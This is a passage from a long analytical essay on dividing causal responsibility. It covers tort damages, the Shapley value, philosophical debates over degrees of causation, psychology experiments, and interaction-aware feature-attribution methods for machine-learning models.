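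Overdetermination is the hardest case for the theory. Suppose either of two fires would have burned down a $200,000 house. Under the theory, each defendant should pay at least the damage their fire would have done alone, which is $200,000, and at most the damage that would have been avoided without it, which is zero. No payment can satisfy both limits, and Ferey and Dehez acknowledge that any division is open to objection. The Shapley value still assigns each defendant half, but only because the payments must sum to $200,000 and fairness requires treating the two alike when nothing distinguishes them.

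So the match gives some support to treating shares as measurements in the first step, where the $40,000 is a real quantity that a better investigation could estimate more accurately. For the indivisible remainder, it supports treating them only as a fair way to divide the payment.

### What the rules encourage people to do

Tort damages also affect how careful people are, which is a separate reason to make payments sum to the loss. Lando and Schweizer consider two firms that can pollute a river full of someone else's fish. Each fish is worth 1, and each firm can prevent its own pollution at a cost of 49.

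| | B pollutes | B does not pollute |
|---|---|---|
| A pollutes | 100 dead fish | 70 dead fish |
| A does not pollute | 70 dead fish | 0 dead fish |

The total cost is lowest, at 98, when both firms prevent their pollution. If both pollute and the court applies the but-for test strictly, each firm owes only 30, because 70 fish would have died even if that firm had not polluted. Neither firm will spend 49 to avoid paying 30, so both go on polluting, and the fishery's owner recovers 60 of the 100 lost.

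The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that the but-for test also allows a good outcome. If B is already clean, A would owe 70 for polluting, so it prefers to spend 49. Both outcomes are stable because neither firm gains by changing its behaviour alone. Lando and Schweizer show that the bad outcome can arise when harms overlap in this way, so that the separate but-for amounts sum to less than the total harm.

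Their remedy is a rule under which careless parties together pay for the full loss and careful parties pay nothing. This works because, in any stable outcome, no party spends more on precautions and damages combined than it would have spent on being careful, so the same is true of all the parties' spending added together. If the damages cover the loss, then precautions plus losses cost society no more than they would if everyone had been careful, which is the lowest possible cost.

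The ordinary Shapley value would charge each polluter 50, the average of 70 and 30, so each would rather spend 49 on cleaning up. But the proof doesn't depend on how the parties split the loss. If A had to pay 60 and B 40, A would clean up first. B would then be the only polluter, would owe 70, and would clean up too. Holding each firm liable under the NESS test also works, as long as the owner recovers the full loss. The incentive argument is therefore a good argument for making damages cover the whole loss, but it doesn't support any particular way of dividing them.

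The model is also limited because it assumes that the parties act at the same time and that courts set the standard of care correctly. Lando and Schweizer add that when accidents are rare and independent, two careless people will seldom cause the same one, so the bad outcome may disappear without any change in the rule.

They nevertheless prefer the Shapley value to the NESS test, partly for its axioms and partly because of cases where one mistake cancels another. In one such case, a doctor prescribes the wrong drug, which would have killed the patient, a loss of 10. A nurse forgets to give it, and the patient survives but gets worse for lack of treatment, a loss of 1. Under the NESS test, the nurse is liable for the setback and the doctor is not, because the patient would have gone untreated whatever the doctor prescribed. The Shapley value is 5 for the doctor and −4 for the nurse. Since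 nobody pays the nurse for forgetting, and the total can't exceed the actual loss, the doctor owes 1 and the nurse owes nothing.

The drug never entered the patient's body, so someone investigating why the patient got worse would need to hear about the nurse. One can still argue for holding the doctor responsible, because the doctor's mistake was far more dangerous and the doctor should have a strong reason not to repeat it.

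## Fourth view: there are no shares to find

On this view, adding another culprit does not reduce the responsibility of the rest. Damages work differently because they have to add up to the loss, which is a fixed amount of money. When one defendant pays less, another defendant or the victim bears more.

Some philosophers argue that responsibility for an outcome is not a fixed quantity, so the amounts that different people bear need not add up to a fixed total. Others argue that no cause of an outcome is more of a cause than any other. One can accept either claim without the other.

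### Responsibility is not a pie

*Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) describes a siege in London in which three police marksmen shot a barrister who was aiming a gun at them. He had wounds to the brain, heart and liver, and the post-mortem found that any one of them could have killed him. If responsibility for a death were a fixed quantity, each marksman would bear a third of it, and a fourth fatal shot would have reduced each share to a quarter.

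In 1985, the philosopher Michael Zimmerman compared this way of thinking to cutting a pie into smaller slices as more people join in, and denied that anyone's responsibility shrinks merely because others are responsible too. On his view, several people can each be fully responsible for one death. Lagnado and colleagues explain that "fully" here means without any reduction, not "solely". They point out that the law treats murder similarly, since having accomplices does not by itself shorten a murderer's sentence.

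Alex Kaiserman, who calls the mistake the "pie fallacy", argues that how responsible someone is depends only on that person, the outcome and the relation between them. Other people can still affect that relation. If B secretly drugs A and A then attacks someone in a frenzy, A is not responsible for the injury, because A had no control. A would be equally innocent if an illness had caused the frenzy.

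Much of the debate concerns two cases that Bernstein, in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, calls Victim and Hardy Victim. In both, two assassins who don't know about each other shoot the same person, who dies. In Victim, either bullet would have been enough on its own, as in case 3. In Hardy Victim, the target is unusually tough and dies only because both bullets hit, as in case 2.

Zimmerman thinks that in both cases each assassin is as responsible as a lone killer would be. A shot kills only if other conditions hold, such as the absence of a wall between the gun and the target. In Hardy Victim, one of those conditions is somebody else's shot, and he sees no reason why that should matter.

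Kaiserman agrees about Victim, because the second bullet doesn't weaken the connection between the first bullet and the death. He disagrees about Hardy Victim, where each bullet only contributed to the death. He argues that when we assign responsibility, we treat the absence of a wall as background and the other bullet as a cause, so each assassin is less responsible than a lone killer.

On Kaiserman's view, two assassins divide the responsibility that one would have had, but responsibility is not a pie, a fixed quantity that must all go to someone. Suppose the second bullet came from a gun that went off by itself on a shelf. The first assassin's bullet contributes exactly as much as before, so the first assassin is exactly as responsible, and nobody is responsible for the rest. This is a good answer to the worry that the view brings back the pie, and it means that people's responsibilities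 can sum to less than one whole as well as to more.

The same point applies when people excuse one person by blaming another. Suppose someone sends a trolley towards ten people, knowing that a bystander will divert it and kill one person instead. People often say that responsibility for the death shifts from the bystander to whoever sent the trolley. Yet if the trolley had run away by accident, the bystander would have faced the same choice for the same reasons, and there would have been nobody else to hold responsible. Kaiserman concludes that the bystander is responsible for the death in both versions, though possibly not to blame in either.

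Kaiserman also accuses Chockler and Halpern of committing the pie fallacy. Their degree of responsibility reverses his ranking, giving each assassin 1/2 in Victim and 1 in Hardy Victim. They motivated it partly with the thought that responsibility is more "diffuse" when a motion passes by a wide margin. The accusation doesn't fit the measure, whose values sum to 6 for a 6–5 victory, but it has more force against the motivating thought. Chockler and Halpern admit that responsibility can also seem more diffuse when a motion passes 100–99 than when it passes 1–0, but their measure gives every winning voter a degree of 1 in both cases.

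### Parfit's rescue mission

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued against using shares to decide what to do. He rejected what he called the share-of-the-total view, on which people who produce a benefit together should each count an equal share of it as the good they have done.

Suppose a hundred miners are trapped underground, and four people can save them by standing on a platform, where their combined weight will raise a lift. Three people are already going, and a fourth could join them or go elsewhere and save ten other lives alone. A fifth is ready to take the empty place on the platform. On the share-of-the-total view, joining counts as saving 25 lives and going elsewhere counts as saving 10, so the fourth person should join. But then only the miners survive, whereas 110 people would survive if the fourth person went elsewhere.

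The Shapley value would also credit each of the four people on the platform with 25 lives. Its defenders can reply that it only divides credit for what has already happened, but people often want an explanation because they have to decide what to do next.

In a case like Victim, neither assassin makes a difference to the death, but Parfit thought it absurd to say that neither acts wrongly. He judged such acts by what people do together, not only by the difference each person makes. Similarly, the modified Halpern–Pearl definition counts the two shots together as the cause.

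### Sartorio's puzzle

Someone could give up the pie and still believe that some causes contribute more than others. Sartorio, in *Causation Doesn’t Come in Degrees*, argues that this is an illusion. The argument has four steps:

- If causal contributions came in degrees, there would be several equally plausible ways to measure them. One is how close a cause comes to being sufficient for the outcome, and another is how close it comes to being necessary.
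- These two measures sometimes rank the same causes in opposite orders.
- No principle tells us which ranking to accept.
- Causal contributions therefore do not come in degrees.

Sartorio gives the example of a dish of beans flavoured with cilantro. The cook uses black beans, but any other beans would have done, whereas nothing could have replaced the cilantro. The beans are the larger ingredient and come closer to being sufficient for the dish, while the cilantro comes closer to being necessary. Sartorio thinks it makes no sense to ask which contributed more overall.

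The case of the assassins produces the same conflict, as Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg explain in *Degrees of Token Causality* when they describe Sartorio's longer 2020 article.

| | Victim (OR) | Hardy Victim (AND) |
|---|---|---|
| Was each shot sufficient? | Yes | No |
| Was each shot necessary? | No | Yes |

Each assassin contributed more in Victim if contribution is measured by sufficiency, but more in Hardy Victim if it is measured by necessity. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility agrees with the necessity measure, while Kaiserman favors sufficiency.

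The third step is the easiest to resist, because the purpose of the question seems to decide which measure to use. An applicant asking whether clearing one record would bring approval needs to know about necessity, while a regulator asking whether the bank refuses people for a bankruptcy alone needs to know about sufficiency. Sartorio could accept all of this, however, because necessity and sufficiency can both be useful properties without there being a need for a third, the amount of causation.

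Bernstein traces the conflict to two ways of thinking about causes. If causing means producing an effect, for instance by transferring energy, then each assassin in Victim fully caused the death and each in Hardy Victim caused half of it. If it means that the effect depends on the cause, each assassin matters more in Hardy Victim. Bernstein supports the second reading with an example in which five soldiers must all press their buttons to launch a weapon at some children. One refuses, and that alone saves the children. Bernstein concludes that it is indeterminate which kind of causation our moral judgments rely on.

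Even if we agreed on a scale of causation, we might not know how to distribute moral responsibility. Suppose a scientist hoists a weapon onto a launch pad for a test, and a politician breaks into the control system and presses the launch button. The scientist transferred far more energy to the weapon, yet the politician seems more responsible for the launch. David Lewis's theory of causation as influence also ranks the scientist higher. It measures influence by how much an effect would change if its cause had been slightly different, and small changes in how the scientist positioned the weapon would have altered the launch more than small changes in how the politician pressed the button.

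The politician's malice accounts for some of the difference, as Bernstein concedes. But suppose two soldiers with the same orders must both press a button to launch a weapon, and one does it by dancing on the button. That soldier uses more energy but doesn't seem to be any more of a cause.

### Contributions that sum to 1

Kaiserman agrees with Sartorio that causing an outcome has no degrees, but he thinks that causes can contribute to it by different amounts. *Causal Contribution in War* (Beebee and Kaiserman, 2020) compares this to the novel *Good Omens*. Terry Pratchett and Neil Gaiman authored it together, so it makes no sense to say that one authored it more than the other, but one of them could have supplied more of the ideas.

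The account starts from a stricter form of the NESS test, in which a group of causes was enough for the outcome and no smaller part of the group was. The measure then compares how likely each event in the group would have made the outcome by itself:

contribution of x_i = P(y | x_i, b) / [ P(y | x_1, b) + … + P(y | x_n, b) ]

Here y is the outcome, x_1 to x_n are the events in the group, and b stands for the background conditions. Suppose a driver's drunkenness and a rainstorm cause a crash together. The probability of a crash was 0.9 given the drunkenness and 0.2 given the rainstorm, so the drunkenness contributed 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82, and the rainstorm about 0.18.

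The contributions within one group of causes always sum to 1. This is consistent with the criticism of the pie because an outcome can have several such groups. In Victim, each bullet forms a group by itself, so each contributes 1.

The table applies the measure to four of the earlier examples, treating both records as equally common and all votes as equally likely.

| | Degree of responsibility (Chockler and Halpern) | Contribution within each group (Kaiserman) |
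|---|---|---|
| Case 2: AND | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| Case 3: OR | 1/2 each | 1 each |
| Case 5: 11–0 | 1/6 each | 1/6 each |
| Case 5: 6–5 | 1 each | 1/6 each |

Kaiserman's measure distinguishes AND from OR, which equal shares of a fixed total cannot do. It does not distinguish the two elections, because each supporter in the 11–0 victory still contributes 1/6 within each of the 252 groups of six they belong to.

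The measure also depends on things that have little to do with the cause itself. In case 2, the bankruptcy's contribution would rise if defaults became more common, because a bankruptcy would then be more likely to lead to a refusal. Beebee and Kaiserman found this awkward when they applied the measure to the ethics of war. Driving munitions to the front might be a large contribution in one situation and a small one in another, so the measure doesn't clearly separate soldiers from civilians, as it would need to do to support some writers' argument that civilians contribute too little to an unjust war to be legitimate targets.

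### Too many measures

Beebee has since argued, with four other philosophers, against degrees of either kind. In *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) list at least seven ways to measure how much of a cause something is. Besides necessity and sufficiency, one could use closeness in time, the energy transferred, the number of separate ways the cause helped produce the effect, the range of possible situations in which it would have done so, or the strength of its power to do so.

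They illustrate the problem with their own paper. Suppose A had the idea but did almost no work, B put in the most hours by chasing references and tidying up, and C wrote most of the words. Asking who contributed more only makes sense if we say more of what, such as hours, words or ideas, and "more causing" doesn't answer that. The co-authors might be most grateful to A for the idea and also think A should do the rewriting, having done so little. No single number for A's contribution would justify both attitudes.

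People who believe in degrees of causation often argue that we need them because courts and ordinary people hold some contributors more responsible than others, which seems to need a causal basis. Baron and colleagues reply that we can skip the degrees of causation. If one person is more of a cause because their act made the outcome more probable, the increase in probability can itself justify holding them more responsible.

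In an example taken from Sartorio, three people each release ten litres of toxic liquid by a lake. All of X's liquid ends up in the water, all of Y's evaporates, and a single drop of Z's gets in. X is more culpable than Z because X caused more pollution. We don't also have to say that X was more of a cause than Z.

This works well whenever the effect comes in amounts. In case 1, the bankruptcy caused three points of the risk score and the default caused one. It doesn't work for a death or a refused loan, where no cause produces more of the outcome than another. For such outcomes, Baron and colleagues suggest using some other quantity, such as how negligent each person was. Juries already do much the same when they compare fault.

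One objection is that the same reasoning would eliminate causation altogether. If a theory defines causes by what would have happened without them, we could describe that instead and drop the word "cause". Baron and colleagues answer that there is no comparable argument for dropping ordinary causation. But ordinary causation also has many competing definitions. The original and modified Halpern–Pearl definitions, for example, differ on whether the bankruptcy in case 3 is a cause or only part of one, and few people conclude from this that nothing caused the refusal.

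Could we combine all the measures into one overall ranking? Baron and colleagues argue that we can't, using a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950 about combining voters' preferences. In their version, the measures take the place of the voters and the causes take the place of the candidates. When there are at least three causes to rank, no method of combining rankings can satisfy all of these conditions:

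- It produces a complete ranking whatever the separate measures say.
- If every measure ranks one cause above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The order of two causes does not depend on how either compares with a third.
- No single measure always decides the result.

The theorem is less decisive here than it looks, because it assumes that only the order of the causes on each measure counts, not the size of the gaps between them. If the measures share a scale, as two probabilities do, we can average them, and an average meets all four conditions. But somebody has to choose the weights, and different weights can reverse the ranking. Sartorio's objection then applies again, because we have no principle for deciding which weights are right.

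### Replies from defenders of degrees

Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees measure causal contribution by counting. For each person, they count the sets of actions that were enough for the outcome but would not have been enough without that person's action. Each person's score is their count divided by the sum of everyone's counts, so the scores add up to 1.

The main example is a committee of five. A motion passes if the first member supports it, or if at least three of the other four do, and all five vote in favour. The first member's vote is essential to 11 of the sets of votes that would pass the motion, and each of the others' votes is essential to 3. Dividing by the total for all five members, 23, gives the first member a score of 11/23 and each of the others 3/23.

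Counting only sufficient sets with no unnecessary votes gives very different scores. The first member then belongs to one set and each of the others to three, so the first member scores 1/13 and the others score 3/13 each. Braham and van Hees reject this version because the first member can do alone everything the others can do. Their reason is sensible, but it relies on already knowing who should score higher. In cases 2 and 3, both versions give each input 1/2, as the Shapley value does.

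The philosopher Huzeyfe Demirtas defended degrees of causation in a 2022 article by appealing to scientific practice. On this view, when we ask which policy contributed most to a country's COVID-19 deaths, we are asking which policy was more of a cause. Baron and colleagues would again compare the policies' effects on the spread of the disease directly, without ranking the policies as causes.

In 2026, Illari and colleagues replied that having many measures and no uniquely correct one is not a problem. Science usually has too many causes to choose from. For example, a British government map of the causes of obesity contains 108 factors and about 300 links between them. It doesn't indicate which matter most, so it doesn't help anyone decide what to change.

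Their own example is a person with type 1 diabetes whose blood glucose falls dangerously low. Exercise, breakfast and an insulin dose may all have contributed. An existing method estimates how much each factor changed the episode's probability, timing and severity, and the patient can choose whichever of these effects matters most. Similarly, nutritionists disagree about how to score a diet but agree that a poor one causes chronic disease.

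They also cite experiments in 16 areas, in which people made better decisions when they saw only the cause most relevant to the decision than when they saw a full causal model. People who saw the most complex models did no better than people who had no information.

This is a good defence of measuring causes, but it comes close to what Baron and colleagues recommend. Both sides are willing to use probability, timing and severity as separate quantities with their own names. Illari and colleagues also agree that degrees of causation cannot settle degrees of moral responsibility. The remaining dispute is largely about whether these quantities should be called degrees of causation. Both positions count against reporting that a factor was "40% responsible" without saying 40% of what.

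### How people judge responsibility

Psychologists have tested whether people treat responsibility as a fixed total to be divided into shares. In team experiments that Illari and colleagues review, participants rated how much each member contributed to the team's result, from 0 to 100. In one cooking contest, a team needed only one high score to win. When three members scored highly, participants rated each of them lower than they rated a member who was the only one to score highly.

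Chockler and Halpern's measure predicts this pattern, since it gives each of three successful cooks a responsibility of 1/3 and a lone successful cook a responsibility of 1. Lagnado and colleagues propose that people also consider how important each member seemed before anyone acted. They conclude from the experiments that people are willing to hold several team members fully responsible for one result, rather than just dividing a fixed amount of responsibility among them.

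Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun reached a more qualified conclusion in their 2011 paper, *Responsibility Is Divisible by Two, But Not by Three or Four*. When people judged equally responsible individuals separately, the percentages they gave added up to about 100 for pairs, but to more than 100 for groups of three or four. People therefore seem to assign each person less responsibility as the group grows, contrary to Zimmerman, but they don't reduce it enough to keep the total at 100.

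None of these experiments can show Zimmerman is wrong. He described the pie as a common mistake, so he would expect evidence that people partly think this way.

Researchers also disagree about what people mean when they give a cause a middling rating. Baron and colleagues suggest that people who do this may just be unsure whether it was a cause at all. Kevin O'Neill and colleagues tested this in *Confidence and gradation in causal judgment* (2022). They first reanalysed four earlier studies and found that most ratings were close to all or nothing, with some in between. In their first experiment, people gave more middling ratings when they were less confident, which supported the suggestion.

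Their second experiment counted against the confidence explanation. As Illari and colleagues describe it, participants read about businesses that dumped waste. In some scenarios one business's waste was enough to cause contamination, and in others it took several. When there were more causes, participants rated each one as a weaker cause but were no less confident. Some were 100% confident that a business was a weak cause. Baron and colleagues cite the study in support of the confidence explanation but don't mention this result.

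So uncertainty explains only some of the middling ratings. *Modeling confidence in causal judgments* (O'Neill, Henne and colleagues, 2024), a later study with 3,020 participants, examined how the normality of a cause affects people's confidence as well.

These results are good evidence that people think of causation as a matter of degree. They show that causation is a matter of degree only if people's intuitions about it are correct, which no rating experiment can establish.

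An experiment by Kominsky and colleagues (2015), which Illari and colleagues also describe, gives some reason to doubt the premise. A player wins a prize only by both rolling a six and tossing heads, yet people rate the six as more of a cause than the heads. Kaiserman's measure gives the same ranking. After a six, the chance of winning is 1/2, and after heads it is 1/6, so the six contributes 3/4 and the heads 1/4.

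When either event would have been enough and both happen, people switch and give the higher rating to the more common one. Kaiserman's measure doesn't predict this, because it gives each event a contribution of 1. The switch shows that people's ratings depend on whether the rule is AND or OR. But the coin and the die do the same things under either rule, so the ratings can't simply measure how much each one did.

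People's ratings of causes don't combine by addition either. In *Plural Causes*, a 2026 study, participants rated single causes and pairs of causes whose prior probabilities were low, intermediate or high. If a pair's rating were a weighted sum of the separate ratings, the pair with low and intermediate probabilities would have been rated the same as the pair with intermediate and high probabilities. Participants rated them differently, so the separate ratings left out something about how the causes worked together.

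## Must shares sum to the whole?

Defenders of complete attribution argue that when a bank turns down one applicant, there is one refusal, so the causes' shares should sum to one. The other three views don't require shares of causation to sum to one. To see the drawbacks of a fixed total, we can score the two simplest kinds of interaction, AND and OR, under several rules.

Besides the removal scores used earlier, we can use addition scores, which measure how much the output rises when we switch on only one record in the baseline file. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) classes both kinds of score, along with the Shapley value, as "summary techniques", which reduce a model's outputs on many subsets of features to one score per feature.

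| | Case 2: AND | Case 3: OR |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Removal from the actual input | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Addition to the baseline | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

Only Shapley values sum to 1 in both cases, and only they are the same in both. Removal measures whether an input was necessary, and addition measures whether it was sufficient. Sartorio's puzzle arises from the conflict between these two measures.

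The zeros in the removal row are also a problem. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) scores moving agents by how much they reduce one another's feasible actions. When two agents accelerate from opposite sides towards a stationary third, each gets a score of 0 because the other would have hit the third agent anyway. The paper accepts this as a limit of scoring individuals and recommends measuring group responsibility in such cases.

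Credit data show the same pattern. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) considers a file with two duplicate indicators of one missed payment. Removing either indicator loses no information, so each scores 0, even though the missed payment matters. If two facts are informative only together, removing either loses all the information, so each gets the full amount. In both cases, the Shapley value of each item is half the total.

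A lender can try to tell the two situations apart by subtracting the removal score from the Shapley value. For evidence against the applicant, the result is positive for the duplicates and negative for the facts that work only together. For evidence in the applicant's favour, the signs are reversed. With more than two facts, the result also depends on how duplication and interaction combine across the file.

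### Why the shares match

The proof that complete, equal shares can't distinguish AND from OR takes two lines:

- If n causes are interchangeable and the rule treats them alike, they all get the same share, s.
- If the shares sum to 1, then n × s = 1, so s = 1/n.

The proof is the same whether all n causes were necessary or any one was enough. Replacing the Shapley value with another complete and symmetric rule doesn't help. Integrated Gradients, for example, gives each input 1/2 for x1·x2 and also for x1 + x2 − x1·x2, which agrees with OR. The proof doesn't use linearity either, an axiom that game theorists quoted in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) consider "not nearly so innocent" as the others.

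*Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) applies the OR case to whole models. Two models that always respond identically each get a Shapley value of 1/2, even though anyone who already has one gains nothing from the other, so a positive share doesn't show that a model adds anything.

Requiring shares to sum to the whole loses more information when there are more causes, because more decision rules produce the same shares. Suppose all eleven members of a committee vote for a motion. Each member gets a share of 1/11 whether the motion needed one vote, six or all eleven. Each member's degree of responsibility would be 1/11, 1/6 or 1, respectively.

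The Shapley value can also give the same shares under different causal rules when the causes are not interchangeable. Kumar and colleagues discuss beetles that grow long wings if they live at a certain temperature and have at least one of two mutations. For a beetle with both mutations, the Shapley value gives the temperature 2/3 and each mutation 1/6. If AND and OR are swapped, the temperature alone is enough for long wings, and so are the two mutations together. The shares stay the same, even though a beetle with both mutations now has long wings at any temperature.

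Swapping AND and OR throughout a rule never changes the Shapley value of any cause. If a cause tips the outcome in one order of arrival under the original rule, it does so in the reverse order under the swapped rule. The Shapley value averages over all orders, so each cause gets the same share under both rules. This is why Ferey and Dehez's polluted pond and collapsing bridge had identical shares.

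### Where the difference goes

The unanimity games used earlier to derive the Shapley value show what the shares leave out. They split any function of on-or-off inputs into separate terms for single inputs and joint terms for combinations. With two inputs and a baseline output of 0, this gives

f(x1, x2) = a1·x1 + a2·x2 + a12·x1·x2

where a1 and a2 are the effects of each input alone and a12 is the interaction. For a larger set T of inputs, the joint term is

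a(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |S|) × v(S), summed over every subset S of T

The Möbius transform adds and subtracts the values of smaller sets so that each set's term contains only the effect its members have as a complete group. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) uses this transform to compare ways of scoring interactions.

| | x1 alone | x2 alone | Joint term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 2: AND | 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
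| Case 3: OR | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Addition, removal and the Shapley value differ only in how much of the joint term they give each input. Addition gives each input none of it, removal gives each all of it, and the Shapley value gives each half. Each input's Shapley value is therefore 1/2 for both AND (0 + 1/2) and OR (1 − 1/2). The Shapley value also splits the joint terms of larger combinations equally among their inputs, as *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) notes for shares of a model's variance.

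The equal split does not depend on how large the inputs are. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies independent features, each with mean 0. In that model, inputs of 100 and 0.01 get equal shares of their product.

The difference between AND and OR disappears when a method has to assign the whole total to individual inputs. A fixed total does not by itself remove the difference, since the three terms in each row of the table also sum to 1 and still distinguish the two cases.

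The difference between AND and OR disappears only when the method averages over arrival orders. If x1 always arrives first, it gets 0 under AND and 1 under OR. Shamail and McWhite (2025), in *A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions*, preserve this information by plotting how much each feature reduces a model's error when it arrives before another feature and when it arrives after. Their L-score runs from −1, where two features help only together, to +1, where whichever comes second adds nothing. Interaction values have the opposite signs. By redundancy they mean features that carry the same information, as duplicate records do, rather than an OR in the model. In their tests, the L-score detected this kind of redundancy and SHAP interaction values did not.

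A fixed total also makes a cause's share depend on how many other causes the modeller counts. Kumar and colleagues show this by adding an exact copy of one feature. Suppose the bank stores the default twice and treats either copy as revealing the other. In case 3, the bankruptcy's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3, because the refusal is now divided among three records. In case 2, its share rises to 2/3. The shares change even though the applicant and the decision are the same. Removal scores have a similar weakness, since the default's score in case 2 falls from 1 to 0 once the default is copied.

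### Reporting interactions as well

If the joint term contains the missing information, the obvious repair is to report it. Several methods do this, and they all begin with the interaction between inputs i and j when a set T of other inputs is already present:

v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

The oldest of these methods, the Shapley interaction index, averages the quantity over the possible sets T. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) introduces scores that also sum to the total. The user chooses the largest size of combination to report. Smaller combinations get their own terms from the decomposition, and combinations of the chosen size also absorb the effects of larger ones. Tsai and colleagues' Faith-SHAP instead finds the scores that best reproduce the model's outputs across all subsets, weighting the subsets as KernelSHAP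 does. If it reports only single inputs, the scores are their Shapley values.

| | AND: inputs, pair | Sum | OR: inputs, pair | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values with the Shapley interaction index | 1/2, 1/2, +1 | 2 | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 0 |
| Shapley–Taylor and Faith-SHAP | 0, 0, +1 | 1 | 1, 1, −1 | 1 |

The repair works for two inputs. All three methods give the pair +1 when both inputs were necessary and −1 when either was enough, and two of them also keep the fixed total. Pair scores can also be useful for analyzing text. Tsai and colleagues examined a model that judges whether film reviews are positive. In a review whose writer "never forgot" a film, the strongest interaction was between those two words, with a score of 0.818.

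A model with n inputs has 2^n − 1 terms, which is 3 for two inputs, 1,023 for ten and 1,048,575 for twenty. Witter and colleagues point out that reporting combinations of every size reproduces the decomposition exactly, but nobody could read a million terms. Stopping at pairs leaves 210 numbers for twenty inputs. The effects of larger combinations must then be assigned elsewhere, and methods differ in where they assign them.

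Dhamdhere and colleagues illustrate this with three inputs that each add 1 to the output, plus a bonus of c if all three are present. Shapley–Taylor gives each pair c/3, so the pairs' shares sum to c. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair c/2, for a total of 1.5c. Faith-SHAP also gives each pair c/2, but it subtracts c/6 from each single input so that all the shares sum to the full output, 3 + c.

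The methods can even disagree about whether two causes help or hinder each other. Tsai and colleagues imagine a job that takes at least two people. Each of eleven workers contributes 1, and each pair loses 0.1 through poor cooperation. Stopping at pairs, the scores for any two workers are:

- Shapley–Taylor: +0.1
- Shapley interaction index: 0
- Faith-SHAP: −0.091

Tsai and colleagues prefer the last answer because it is close to the 0.1 that each pair loses. The positive score also has a basis, since nobody can do the job alone. The four Shapley axioms allow many indices when extended to combinations, so each method adds its own requirement. The Shapley interaction index also does not satisfy efficiency.

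A pair score can be misleading. If three people all vote for a motion that needs two votes, the Shapley interaction index gives every pair 0, as though no two voters interacted. This is because it averages two opposite effects. A pair's votes are enough to pass the motion when the third voter is absent, which contributes +1, but they are partly redundant when the third is present, which contributes −1. Shapley–Taylor gives each pair 1/3.

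Researchers can search for the few combinations that matter instead of listing them all. According to *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026), such searches now work on large language models. If all of ten inputs are necessary, the decomposition has a single term, but if any one of the ten is enough, it has all 1,023 terms, each equal to +1 or −1. A search for a few large terms would easily find the first mechanism but would be less effective for the second.

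### When no pair does anything

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, tested pair scores on a three-way XOR, a function where only the full set of causes has any effect. It returns 1 if an odd number of its three inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. To leave out an input, they replace it with a fair coin toss. Any remaining toss makes either output equally likely, so the expected output stays at 1/2 until all three inputs are known, when it moves to 0 or 1. The terms for single inputs and pairs are therefore all 0, and the three-way term is +1/2 or −1/2.

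They prove that pair scores either miss this effect or wrongly assign it to pairs. One group of indices, including Shapley–Taylor and Faith-SHAP, gives every pair 0. The other, including the Shapley interaction index, gives every pair +1/4 when the output is 1 and −1/4 when it is 0. People often read a positive score as cooperation and a negative one as redundancy, so the same mechanism would seem to change with the input. Comparing the score's sign with the direction of the output's change would fix that, but the score would still suggest that pairs have an effect.

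Shapley–Taylor gives the pairs 0 only if it also reports the triple, where the missing effect then appears. If it stops at pairs, Dhamdhere and colleagues' formula divides the three-way term among the pairs, giving each +1/6 or −1/6. Aghilar and colleagues' theorem shows an exact failure only in the three-way XOR. They expect the same problem in other systems whose effects all come from combinations of three or more, but they don't claim that pair scores fail everywhere.

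Their alternative gives each input three numbers instead of one. It measures how much adding the input reduces the model's prediction error, first by itself and then alongside every possible set of other inputs:

- Unique: the smallest reduction in any setting.
- Redundant: the reduction when the input is added by itself, minus the smallest reduction.
- Synergistic: the largest reduction in any setting, minus the reduction when the input is added by itself.

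In case 2, a record produces no reduction alone and the full reduction once the other record is present, so its profile is 0, 0, 1. In case 3, it produces the full reduction alone and none once the other is present, so its profile is 0, 1, 0. Each input to the three-way XOR has the profile 0, 0, 1/2. An input's three numbers sum to the largest reduction it can achieve, but the total across inputs is not fixed.

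The profile also fails to distinguish some cases that differ. When eleven people vote for a motion, each gets 0, 0, 1 whether the motion needs six votes or all eleven, because in both cases a vote achieves nothing alone and decides the result in some setting. The degree of responsibility does distinguish these cases. The profile also depends on the error measure. In case 1, the two records only add points to a risk score, but squared error would give the bankruptcy a unique value of 9 and a redundant value of 6. With absolute error, the profile is 3, 0, 0, as one would expect.

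Another option is to give up scores and name the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the output, which is one record in case 3 and both in case 2. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studies how hard such sets are to find in neural networks. If a network only adds up separate functions of its inputs, the number of checks needed to find the set grows in proportion to the number of inputs. If the network also contains interactions, even among a small fixed number of inputs at a time, the problem is as hard in the worst case as for a general network. The paper gives practical methods for when the interactions overlap little, or when users accept a stricter test that may return a larger set than necessary.

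### When a sum is enough

A defender of the Shapley value can accept all of this and reply that a summary does not have to identify the mechanism. An average income doesn't reveal how incomes are distributed, but people still find it useful. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which brings 26 explanation methods into one framework, calls the Shapley value "the most complete summary of how a model works". It also concedes that users can find Shapley values hard to interpret.

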